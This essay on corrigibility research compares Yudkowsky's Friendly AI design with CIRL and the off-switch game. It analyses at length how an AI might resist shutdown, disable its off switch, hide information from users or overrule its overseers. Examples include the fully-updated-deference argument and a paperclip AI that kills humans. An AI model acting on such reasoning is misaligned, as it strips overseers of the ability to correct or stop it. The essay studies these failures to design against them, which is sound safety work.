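Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a robot cannot avoid these assumptions by learning people's values and errors together, however much it observes. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns that reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The robot sees only the behaviour, and many combinations of planner and reward function would produce it.

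| What H wants | How she chooses | What she makes | What R should make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staples | Picks the best option | Two staples | 90 staples |
| Paperclips | Picks the worst option | Two staples | 90 paperclips |
| Nothing | Makes two staples regardless | Two staples | Anything |

More data will not help, because the proof already assumes that the robot knows what the person would do in every possible situation. For any reward function, some planner would turn it into exactly that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever the robot does, some reward function consistent with the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

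Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by using Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function together by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. By this measure, the person who wants paperclips and always picks the worst option is about as simple as the one who wants staples and picks the best, because the program only has to reverse two signs. The person who wants nothing is simpler than any realistic human, because her program only has to describe her behaviour.

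A realistic account has to include the strength of each bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is a conjecture, because nobody has a full account of human biases to measure. The point about reversed signs does not depend on that conjecture, although it does assume a reasonable programming language.

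Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they go wrong, which it cannot learn from observation alone. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about who is being irrational. The Boltzmann formula is one such assumption. It requires β to be positive, which rules out the person who picks the worst option.

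### Whether shapers avoid the problem

The traffic AI can rely on simplicity to predict what the programmers would have said about vehicle 4145, because that is a prediction about behaviour. Simplicity becomes unreliable when the AI must then separate the causes of a statement into a principle to keep and an error to correct.

Yudkowsky's AI has more evidence than a robot watching someone make staples, because it can ask the programmer for her reasons, and for the reasons behind those. But her answers are also behaviour, so the theorem covers everything she would ever type. A programmer who wanted the opposite of what she said, and was consistently bad at getting it, could give the same answers.

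The AI might instead look inside the programmer's head, as Yudkowsky suggests for anchors. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this possibility using the example of Alice, a poker player whose hand beats anything but four tens. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want his money and have calculated that four tens are unlikely. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he has the four tens. If Alice were a program, reading her code could show which explanation is right, but only if the variable names meant what they appeared to mean. A brain scan would be even harder to interpret, because neurons have no names.

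Shapers can get past the theorem by supplying a normative assumption at the start. Yudkowsky requires the AI to begin with the belief that altruism is good and rationalization is bad, and he thinks it "shouldn't even matter where this belief comes from". The AI can then identify which causes of a judgement to discard, which it could not do from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann proved sixteen years later that some such assumption is necessary, and Yudkowsky's is the kind they call for.

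It is less clear that such a small seed is enough. The AI also has to recognize rationalization, which requires a theory of how human reasoning goes wrong. Yudkowsky expected people's justifications to lead back to principles that all humans share, so that two AIs taught by different programmers would end up with similar philosophies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence against this. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions. If judgements about what counts as an error vary this much, the seed would have to contain much more than a dislike of rationalization, or the two AIs might not agree.

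*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) carries out one step of the procedure in a narrow setting. It models people who act sensibly on false beliefs because they have forgotten something, such as where they left their phone. The program simulates what people with different memory capacities might remember, then gives more weight to the simulations that predict what the user does. In a simulated maze, where the user had to remember an object and then turn left or right, the program identified the user's memory capacity in fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could use this result to decide whether to give a small reminder or say directly what to do.

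This is roughly how an AI would find the false belief C. But Zhu and colleagues give the program the rules of the maze and the general form of the memory model beforehand. The program then infers what the user remembers, not what she values. With those assumptions, the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe does not arise.

### When H cannot see everything

In the original CIRL game, H also knows the current state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues including Stuart Russell, drops this assumption, so each player may see things that the other does not. The paper examines whether an assistant that fully shares H's goal would ever keep information from her.

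The assistant often has good reason to inform H. In one example, the assistant tries to install some software and succeeds half the time. H can then run an experiment, which gains 1 if the installation succeeded and loses 2 if it failed. If she doesn't know the result, her best choice is to skip the experiment and get 0. If the assistant first switches on the error log, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to hide anything from H to achieve the best joint result.

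An assistant that knows something H doesn't may have to hide information from her in order to help her. Suppose H asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on her computer. If it cannot send her a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. H then picks a version that works, without needing to know that the list was incomplete. If the assistant can tell her which version to choose, it has no reason to hide the rest, though Emmons and colleagues point out that real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

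The assistant may also interfere with what H sees in order to learn her preferences. For example, H is choosing between two computers that both have fast ordinary processors, and the assistant needs to learn whether she prefers those or graphics processors. Her choice won't reveal this, because both computers have the same kind of processor. If the assistant makes one computer appear to have graphics processors, it can learn the answer from her choice, but it has shown her something false. The assistant doesn't have this reason to interfere if H can state her preferences directly.

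H's own errors provide a further reason. She has to choose between two settings for a command, and her choices follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The worse setting is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4, so she chooses it 98.2 per cent of the time and gets an average value of 3.93. With the manual, she nearly always chooses correctly when the difference is 7, but only 73 per cent of the time when it is 1, and her average falls to 3.86. The assistant should therefore give her the summary.

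Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which H picks one of five products. Each product's value has two parts, one that H can see and one that the assistant may see, and the assistant can hide products from her. When H chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to choosing for her. As her choices improved, hiding products did more harm, because it kept her from using what she knew.

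They avoid calling any of this deception. If H knows the assistant's policy, she can allow for what it hides, so her beliefs become less certain but stay well calibrated. A real user seldom knows an assistant's policy, and the user who saw the imaginary graphics processors would reasonably feel deceived. Yudkowsky gave the AI a duty to keep its programmers accurately informed, but the assistant in the game has no such duty and is open with H only when openness raises the reward.

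H can now be wrong about which setting is better, but she still knows θ, so she is never wrong about what makes a setting better. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also assume that H knows θ in their 2026 version of the game. H cannot, in any of these models, be a programmer who has reasoned from a false belief to a mistaken moral judgement, which is the case shapers are meant to handle.

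## Why each design accepts correction

A programmer may later discover that she taught an AI a mistaken moral judgement, and the AI needs a reason to let her correct it. The AI with three certain supergoals had no such reason, because it counted deleting any of them as a loss. Yudkowsky notes that changing its goals might be rational if someone threatened to destroy it otherwise, though cheating would be better if the AI thought it could get away with it.

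ERS removes the conflict by letting evidence correct supergoals as it already corrects subgoals. An AI that pursues Friendliness would serve that goal badly if it made its current description of Friendliness permanent.

The AI accepts correction because it is uncertain about its goal. Yudkowsky rejects the simpler idea of adding a higher supergoal that requires the AI to let the programmers make changes.

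### Four conversations about love

He explains the rejection with four imaginary conversations. In each, the programmer begins by ordering the AI to love mommy and daddy, and the AI responds with a plan to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In the first, the AI is certain of its goal and carries on despite the programmer's protest.

In the second conversation, the programmer has added a higher supergoal, which the AI takes to be his satisfaction with its goal system. This fixes the first fault, since the AI now drops the copies as soon as he objects, but it also leads the AI to offer to rewire his brain. Any supergoal of pleasing the programmers has this weakness, because the AI may get more approval by changing the programmers than by behaving well.

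The third AI has causal validity semantics. It treats the programmer's words as a good approximation of what a sane version of him would want, and it takes a change of mind as a sign that he has learned something. It agrees to revise its goals immediately, but by then it has already transformed the Midwest. It accepts correction but does not habitually seek it before acting.

Before the fourth conversation, the programmer integrates ERS better and adds ethical injunctions, which are rules against acts that the AI is likely to misjudge. He also runs "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI works out how it would have coped with a problem if it had known less or reasoned badly. The AI again concludes that it should probably make the copies. It then considers that it has been wrong about its goals before, and that a ten-second delay would do far less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake,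 so it asks the programmer, who is horrified.

The fourth AI still has the wrong idea of love, and it checks partly because the programmer has gone over this kind of case with it. The conversation doesn't show that it would also check a plan that seemed harmless to it.

### What a question is worth

When Yudkowsky's AI is choosing between two accounts of Friendliness, asking the programmers raises its chance of being right from 50 to 90 per cent. If a correct choice is worth 10 and a wrong one nothing, asking raises the expected value from 5 to 9. The AI should therefore ask unless the drawbacks of asking outweigh this gain of 4. The programmers don't have to give it a separate goal of asking questions.

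The same calculation gives the AI a reason to keep the programmers' access open. If it disabled the interface they use to make changes, it would be back at 50 per cent. Yudkowsky expected an AI that understood how correction works to derive for itself a rule against disabling the interface.

### The off-switch game

The CIRL paper does not discuss off switches, but the same four researchers soon applied its framework to them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot, R, that is considering a single action. The action is worth U to the human, H. She knows U, and R has only a probability distribution over it. R wants to maximize value for H and has three options:

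| R's choice | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | R bypasses the off switch and does it | U |
| Switch itself off | Nothing | 0 |
| Wait | R proposes the action, and H allows it or switches R off | U if she allows it, 0 if she doesn't |

A rational H allows the action when U is positive and switches R off when U is negative, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. R doesn't know U when it chooses, so it values waiting at the average of this amount, E[max(U, 0)]. Acting is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is never worse than either, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0.

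Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 7 − 3 = 4. Waiting is worth 7, because H stops the bad action and R loses nothing. The difference of 3 is R's incentive to leave the switch alone.

The incentive shrinks but remains when R is confident. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) uses Stuart Russell's example of an assistant that may book a hotel for its user. If the assistant thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. The assistant still prefers to ask, but asking would not be worthwhile if the user's lost time and annoyance outweighed the gain of 0.5.

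The result depends on H's decision being connected to U. Suppose R has a fixed reward of 4 for acting and expects somebody to press the switch half the time, whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth 2, so R disables the switch. If the fixed reward is −4, waiting is worth −2, and R's best option is to switch itself off. In *The Off Switch*, a talk about this work, Hadfield-Menell concludes that almost any fixed reward makes such an agent either useless or dangerous.

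Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a press of the off switch that is unrelated to U to a lightning strike, which also stops the robot but gives it no information about what H wants. Yudkowsky's AI similarly distinguishes words that a programmer typed from words that it fed into its own keyboard input.

### When the human's veto is wrong

If H makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting loses some of its advantage. In the worked example, she approves the good action with probability 1 − ε, which contributes 7 − 7ε, and approves the bad one with probability ε, which subtracts 3ε. Waiting is therefore worth 7 − 10ε, which is more than the 4 from acting only when ε is below 0.3.

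That limit is also the probability that the action is bad. When the possible benefit and harm of an action are equal in size, a robot that favours acting will wait only if H is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. The 90 and 50 per cent in Yudkowsky's example easily meet this condition, because his AI could only guess without asking. If the AI had already been 90 per cent sure of the right account, asking programmers who were right 90 per cent of the time would have added nothing.

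The two kinds of human error do not matter equally. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let H's error rate depend on whether the action is good or bad, which gives

value of waiting = p₊(1 − ε₊)e₊ + p₋ε₋e₋

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the action is good or bad, e₊ and e₋ are its average values in those cases, and ε₊ and ε₋ are H's error rates. With the figures above, waiting is worth 7 − 7ε₊ − 3ε₋. A mistaken approval only allows what R would have done anyway, so even if H approved every bad action, R would do no worse than if it had acted alone. Only mistaken vetoes give R a reason to disable the switch. If H never approved a bad action but vetoed more than 43 per cent of good ones, R would do better without her.

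The programmer in Yudkowsky's 100,000 worlds would do very well by this measure, because she objects correctly in 9,000 worlds and mistakenly in only 9. If a good action helps as much as a bad one harms, an AI that believed those figures would expect to gain a thousand times as much from her vetoes as it would lose from them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the opposite extreme with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows that it should drive safely, and the toddler cannot tell whether it is doing so, so giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. They also derive a formula for R's incentive to wait when its beliefs about U follow a bell curve:

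incentive = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

μ is R's average estimate of U, and σ² is the variance, which measures its uncertainty. The slope is how fast H's chance of approving rises as U rises. A correction is any case in which H overrules what R would have done by itself. The second term is what R would lose if corrections came at random, like lightning, and the first is what it gains because they don't.

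Designers could strengthen the incentive by making R more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but R would then be less useful to H. In the paper's simulations, R produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty did more harm when R had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if H is only boundedly rational, R will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

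### Listening and obeying

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their argument "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information, a version of which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. By this theorem, an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule never expects to do worse by receiving free information before it decides. Yudkowsky's argument for asking works the same way, so both designs accept correction at least partly because information about the goal is useful.

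However, the theorem is about hearing an answer, and correction also requires the machine to act on it. Suppose R hears H's veto but is free to ignore it. If H errs 20 per cent of the time, her veto lowers the probability that the action is good from 70 to 37 per cent, so R stops. If she errs 40 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 61 per cent, and R goes ahead. Listening has not made R worse off, which is consistent with the theorem, but H has not stopped it.

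Neth gives two reasons why a robot uncertain about H's preferences might not defer. First, it might not value learning, since Good's theorem can fail for agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes or that doubt they will update correctly. A sophisticated AI would have reason to doubt this, because exact Bayesian updating is often computationally intractable. Second, the robot might misread H's answer. In the hotel example with values from −10 to 90, asking becomes worse than booking if the assistant mishears "yes" and "no" slightly more than 1 per cent of the time.

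The first objection is weaker in the original game, where H physically holds the switch and never errs. Waiting is then at least as good as acting whatever U is, so even a very cautious robot should wait, and it doesn't have to interpret her answer. The objection becomes serious when her answer can mislead the robot, or when the robot itself decides how to respond.

A closer parallel is that each machine compares its own reliability with the human's. R obeys H if R is more likely to be wrong than H. Yudkowsky writes that, for the AI to give weight to its programmers' beliefs about its ethical injunctions, an unbiased judge should find them "more likely to be right than the (current) AI", or at least find it safer to follow them. In both cases, the value of information depends on this comparison, because an answer less reliable than the machine's own opinion may never change what the machine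 does.

The designs differ in whether the machine doubts its own reasoning. In the off-switch game, R's probabilities are correct by assumption, so it knows exactly how likely it is to be wrong. Yudkowsky's AI has to consider that its own reasoning may be broken. He asks it to imagine a future version of itself, knowing only that this version has decided to hide its thoughts from the programmers. The programmers might be making a terrible mistake that justifies this, but he thinks it more likely that the AI has gone wrong, and more disastrous if it has. The present AI should therefore support safeguards that would stop it from hiding its thoughts, such as recording them in storage it cannot alter.

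For the same reason, he wants a young AI to follow human decisions even when they look catastrophic to it, once it has objected as much as possible. The robot car acts on its own judgement that its passenger is a toddler, but a young AI that came to see its programmers as toddlers would have to consider whether that belief was itself a malfunction.

Yudkowsky also expects a more mature AI to undo most human mistakes, which makes a wrong correction less harmful. In the worked example, R lost the whole 10 when H mistakenly vetoed the action. If R could raise the matter again later and lost only 1 through the delay, waiting would be worth 7 − 3.7ε and would beat acting as long as H's error rate, ε, stayed below about 81 per cent. The chance to fix mistakes later doesn't help with corrections that permanently damage the AI's goals, and Yudkowsky says someone should discuss such corrections with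 the AI.

Repeated decisions can also weaken deference. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, consider a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other 1. In this version, H can ask R to shut down but cannot force it to. R proposes the bad action, and H tells it to shut down. R correctly infers that the action is bad, but with 99 rounds left it expects to do better by staying on and proposing the other action.

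Freedman and Gleave restore deference by giving H a third answer, which rejects the proposal without telling R to shut down. If she still chooses shutdown, R can conclude that it has nothing better to propose. The programmer in the fourth conversation can go further than rejecting a proposal, because he can explain what he meant by love. Freedman and Gleave also note that their disobedient robots usually pause or ask again and seldom take the action that H rejected, so the failure may be fairly mild.

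### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

H knows everything relevant in the original off-switch game. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each player private information instead. In their main example, H wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

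| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, H cannot tell whether she is approving legacy or modern code. The average value is −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The expected result is 1. The players do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then averages 1, and modern code averages 2.5 because H stops it on version 1.0, so the expected result is 1.75. Even though the assistant shares H's goal and H is perfectly rational, the best policy is to run the code without asking her half the time.

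Garber and colleagues prove that if one player knows everything relevant that the other does, that player can make the decision alone without any loss. But giving H more information can make it best for the assistant to defer to her less. In another version of the example there are three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When H sees only the first digit, the assistant does best by always waiting, for an expected result of 1. When she sees the whole number, it does best by running one type of code without asking, and the expected result rises to 4/3. Better information never lowers the best achievable result, but it can change who should make which decisions.

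Bypassing H matters even though she gets more reward as the game defines it. Garber and colleagues warn that this reward may leave out some of what she cares about, and H cannot object on those grounds if she is bypassed.

A seed AI that outgrew its programmers would be in a similar position, since they might still know more about Friendliness while it knew more about nearly everything else. Yudkowsky's rule that the AI must never hide its thoughts matters here because Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can tell H everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. The proof requires a channel wide enough for all of those observations. With a narrower channel, allowing the assistant even one more possible message can change it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. Programmers reading the thoughts of a much faster mind would have a narrow channel, even if the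 AI hid nothing.

Later papers make the game more realistic. *The Oversight Game* (2025) examines when to use limited human oversight if both players know the facts and the goal. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), only H knows her preferences, only the AI knows how good its proposals are likely to be, and each must decide how far to rely on the other. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether machines that would each defer when alone still defer when there are several of them. If each expects the others to act without consulting anyone, it may lose too much by waiting.

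### Deference as a goal of its own

Some recent designs no longer rely on uncertainty to make the machine defer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the single-round game of Garber and colleagues and specifies a small set of utilities that guarantee corrigibility in that game. One of its definitions includes a direct check of whether the off switch still works. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts an existing goal into one that accepts updates.

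Both papers make deference part of the goal itself, which is close to the approach Yudkowsky rejected after the second conversation. He objected that an AI told to satisfy its programmers can manufacture their satisfaction. *Corrigibility Transformation* addresses a similar danger by requiring that the AI neither prevent people from pressing the shutdown button nor cause them to press it. An AI that met these conditions would not need to believe its programmers are wiser than itself, a belief that ERS and the off-switch game both require.

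## When each design stops deferring

An AI that defers to people because they know more about its goal has less reason to defer as it learns. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, raises this as an objection to using uncertainty about the goal to make an AI accept shutdown. The blogger Scott Alexander describes the Arbital article as a reply from Yudkowsky's institute to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022).

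### The sixth option

Suppose an AI gives each of three utility functions, U1, U2 and U3, a one-third probability of being the right one. No outcome is close to the best under all three. The AI believes that the humans know which function is right and would do fairly well by it if left to themselves. When the AI starts to act on U1, its programmers move towards the shutdown button. The AI infers that U1 is wrong and now gives U2 and U3 a probability of one half each.

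The original example has no figures, but simple ones make the options easier to compare. Suppose the AI's best outcome under one function is worth 100 by that function and 0 by the others. If the AI divides its resources between two functions, the result is worth 50 by each. The humans can reach 60 by whichever function is right.

| What the AI does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Continues with U1 | 0 |
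| Switches to U2 | 50 |
| Switches to U3 | 50 |
| Divides its resources between U2 and U3 | 50 |
| Shuts down and leaves the humans to it | 60 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns which function is right, then optimizes it | Nearly 100 |

With only the first five options, the AI should shut down, even though it could achieve more than the humans if it knew what to aim for. The case for shutting down grows stronger with more candidate utility functions. If 50 were equally likely, the AI's own best guess would be worth only 2, so the humans would not have to be very good to beat it. With two candidates, the case can easily fail. Arbital's article points out that if U2 is about paperclips and U3 is about staples, a universe filled half with each would probably score better than anything humans would do.

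The sixth option removes the AI's reason to shut down. The AI can stay on, study the humans until it knows which function is right, and then do a better job than they would. It was willing to shut down because it believed the humans would act on the right function, but if they do, it can learn that function by watching them.

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the researchers who devised the off-switch game had already warned that a robot with another source of the same information might disable its off switch, learn what it needed, and only then decide what to do.

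Designers might try to block the sixth option by making the AI believe that it cannot learn which function is right. The humans' behaviour must then look much the same to the AI whichever function is right. If that behaviour is reasonably good under all the remaining candidates, the AI can probably find something even better under all of them. If the behaviour is unrelated to the right function, the AI has no reason to defer to the humans. In either case, the AI eventually learns all it can, averages over the remaining uncertainty, and acts as though it had a single fixed goal, much as a CIRL robot does in its deployment phase.

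### Resisting before it has learned

The AI can have a reason to resist shutdown before it finishes learning. It can't yet predict whether it will end up with U2 or U3, but it can already predict that it will then do better than the humans, and a shutdown now would prevent that. Arbital's article connects this to the general Bayesian principle that people shouldn't expect to change their minds in a predictable direction, because anyone who is sure that tomorrow's evidence will convince her should already be convinced today.

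An AI in this position might still ask many questions, because the answers are valuable to it and asking may be the fastest way to learn. It would behave like an attentive assistant until somebody tried to switch it off. Programmers who saw it asking for guidance could easily conclude that it would also accept being stopped.

### If one of the candidates is right

Suppose one of the three functions does describe what the humans want. If the AI ignores the button and learns which one it is, the humans get nearly 100 instead of 60, so its refusal to shut down is good for them. A CIRL robot with a correct prior and a correct model of H is in this position, because the goal it is learning is by definition H's own reward.

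A robot that has learned everything may also shut down willingly. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL robot will shut down when it is certain that a vigilant human would ask it to, provided that it knows her values and what she has observed, and that it has control over the shutdown. The proof also requires that she never ask for a shutdown, even by mistake, when it would be better for the robot to stay on.

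The table may also undervalue shutting down. Rather than carry on alone, the humans would probably repair and restart the AI, or build a better one, and reach nearly 100 after some delay. An AI that expected this would lose little by letting them shut it down.

None of this helps if the prior is wrong. Suppose the humans want V, which is not on the AI's list. Like the robot that could not learn about rubber bands, the AI will settle on whichever of its three functions best fits the evidence. If it were repaired, it would pursue V instead. Because that may be worth almost nothing by any of the three functions, the AI has a strong reason to prevent the repair. It also has a reason to stop programmers from adding V to its list, just as the AI with three certain supergoals had a reason to stop a programmer from deleting one.

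On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander illustrates the problem with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which it thinks is probably blue. The humans try to switch it off and argue that they know their favourite colour better than it does. It asks them what the colour is, they say red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain and did learn from the humans, but only about colour.

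Uncertainty about goals can still be useful despite this argument. An AI that is far from learning everything it can may cooperate for some time, and its designers could use that time to improve their models of human values and errors. Arbital's article also grants that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than a full description of them. But designers cannot count on uncertainty to protect them from a bad rule. With a good rule, they could let the AI improve itself at any speed and would have little need to correct it. According to the article, no formal proposal for such a rule had survived criticism as of 2017.

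### When disobedience serves the human

The loss of deference looks more attractive in everyday cases, such as the self-driving car with a toddler on board. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out what a robot gives up by always obeying. In the paper's model, H knows θ and gives an order at each step, and R decides whether to follow it. The paper mostly studies a simplified version in which one decision doesn't affect the next.

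"Should Robots Be Obedient?" defines R's autonomy advantage as the extra reward R earns over simply following orders. If R uses Bayes' rule with a correct model, this advantage is never negative, and R obeys every order only if H is perfectly rational. As R learns θ, it increasingly obeys only the orders that are best for H. If she gives the best order nine times in ten, R will eventually obey her about nine times in ten. A more error-prone H gains more in the long run from a robot that can disobey, though R learns more slowly from her because her orders are noisier evidence.

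This is fully updated deference with a good outcome, which depends on R having the right model. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with wrong models, using orders that depended on ten features of each action. A robot that was missing some of the features disobeyed more than it should have, and it could do worse than one that obeyed every order. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that designers should err toward giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

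They also found that a cruder method of learning has advantages. A robot using this method picks the θ that makes H's orders so far most probable, without starting from a prior. Unlike the ideal Bayesian robot, it follows her first order as long as some θ would make that order the best one, and it behaves the same even if its estimate of how often she errs is wrong.

The crude method gives designers a simple test for missing features. R obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen to obey if that order had come first. If it often would not have, its model probably leaves out something that H cares about, and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to obey, but to "err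 on the side of obedience" until then.

### A sign error and a shutdown button

Ryan Carey published an objection in 2017, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, with support from Yudkowsky's institute. He considers a robot, R, that has the correct prior over θ but a faulty formula for turning θ into reward. H can order a safe action, worth 1, or a risky one, worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer's sign error makes R value the risky action at 54 when θ is 1.

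The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. It can learn θ perfectly from H's orders and still make the wrong choice. A sign error and θ = 1 occur together 5 per cent of the time, which subtracts 2.5 from the average result. H earns at most 2 in the remaining cases, which adds at most 1.9 to the average, so she would be better off without the robot.

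A shutdown button makes no difference if R decides whether to respond to it. The faulty robot expects a large reward from carrying on, so it ignores the button. If the programmers hard-code R to shut down on command, H can order the safe action and press the button if R does something else. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

Hard-coding fails if R can find a plan in which nobody gets the chance to press the button. The programmers could offer R a large reward for shutting down, but then even a working robot would shut down and be useless. They could instead give R exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. This works if avoiding the button would reduce R's reward even slightly, but not if avoiding it would increase the reward a little, for instance because R could use the button's parts for something else.

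The earlier theorems don't cover these cases because they assume that the robot ends up with correct beliefs about the reward. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for when everything else has failed, so it should work even if the rest of the system has errors. He proposes giving the robot a small override module, simple enough for programmers to verify, and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks such a system could feasibly be described within CIRL.

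He also found a gap in the test for missing features. Suppose R cannot tell two actions apart, one good and one bad, and always performs the bad one. H keeps ordering the good action, and R's predictions of her orders look perfect. R therefore passes the test and then does harm at every step. If the good action were shutting down, R would ignore every request to do so.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug, as Carey does. The two sides disagree less than this implies, since both expect a robot with a wrong model to disobey when it shouldn't. They differ on how far to trust the robot to notice that its model is wrong. Missing features leave signs in H's orders that R can detect, but the sign error and the confused actions may not. That is a good reason to want a button that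 works without R's agreement.

### Russell's reply

Alexander sent his account to Russell and Yudkowsky and published some of their answers on Astral Codex Ten. Russell's main objection was that an AI can become certain of a very bad goal only if somebody gives it a prior that rules out everything else, such as a prior that people must want paperclips in one of three colours. He proposed that the AI start with a weak prior and converge gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously in the meantime.

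Yudkowsky replies that the AI doesn't need to be certain to stop exploring. It stops when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, and it can predict that point and protect itself beforehand. He expects that, under any learning rule anyone now knows how to state, the average of the remaining possibilities will by then be so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about.

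Russell also considers a prior that excludes the true function but includes one that differs from it by 0.1 per cent. He argues that if the AI maximizes this second function, people will still get at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. His argument holds if the 0.1 per cent measures how much value people lose. But two functions can agree about nearly every outcome and still have very different best outcomes, as with Alice's reward function, which was wrong only about lava.

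Russell's third argument applies the off-switch game to the sixth option, "keep observing." This is an action like any other, so the AI can announce it and let the human decide. The AI would bypass her only if it already knew what she would say. Russell doesn't see a problem if observing is certain to be harmless, and if that isn't certain, the AI has a reason to ask.

That answer works if the human's decision serves the AI's goal, as it does in the original off-switch game. In Arbital's example, the humans' goal is only similar to the AI's. If the AI expects them to switch it off for the sake of something it doesn't value, their veto is a loss by its own measure. Mistaken vetoes can also be a loss to the AI, even when it shares the humans' goal.

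Alexander thought the crux was whether the AI could end up with an "uncorrectably wrong model" of what people want. Yudkowsky accepted that learning values is progress towards what he and Alexander call a Sovereign, an AI that people would never need to stop, but denied that it is progress towards an AI that people can stop. If the designers left out a line of code, the AI would not let them add it later.

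More recent work supports part of his position. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no agent maximizing a single stream of reward can meet five standard criteria for corrigibility in every problem of a certain class, even if it is uncertain about the state of the world. But the problems in this class include an action that replaces all later rewards with a large constant. A CIRL robot cannot change θ, so it would gain nothing from that action, and the theorem therefore does not directly refute Russell's proposal.

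### Independence as an aim

Yudkowsky treated the end of deference very differently in 2001. To describe a perfect Friendly AI, he imagined a later researcher writing a work called *Creating Friendlier AI* that proposed a better design and a completely different philosophy. The perfect AI would redesign itself along those lines, and people would trust its philosophy more than its programmers'.

He was describing an ideal, but he also lists independence from the programmers among the aims of shaper/anchor semantics, which was part of the actual design. He expected a well-built AI to prefer independence explicitly, and he thought that two people who shared this preference would quite probably build identical AIs.

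The AI was supposed to become independent in stages, and once mature it could "correct the corrections" it had accepted when young. The young AI's foresight is therefore less dangerous than in Arbital's example, unless the AI expects a permanent shutdown or a change that would prevent its future self from seeing the mistake.

An AI with only the basic form of ERS might keep deferring to its programmers even if it barely trusts them. In a footnote, Yudkowsky considers an AI that gives its programmers' statements about where Friendliness comes from a probability of just 1 per cent. If it has no other source of information, it will behave exactly as though the probability were 99 per cent. He presents this partly as a joke, but the enormously powerful AI he describes would stop obeying people as soon as it found a source it trusted more. This is another form of the off-switch researchers' warning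 about alternative information.

### What each prior has to get right

The objection also applies to ERS, because an ERS machine, like a CIRL robot, values correction as a source of information. ERS is more vulnerable to it in one respect. A fully updated CIRL robot has learned what H herself wants, so it overrules her only when she acts against her own wants by mistake. An ERS AI, however, may decide once fully updated that its programmers are wrong about Friendliness and overrule even their considered judgement, and they have no special authority to appeal to.

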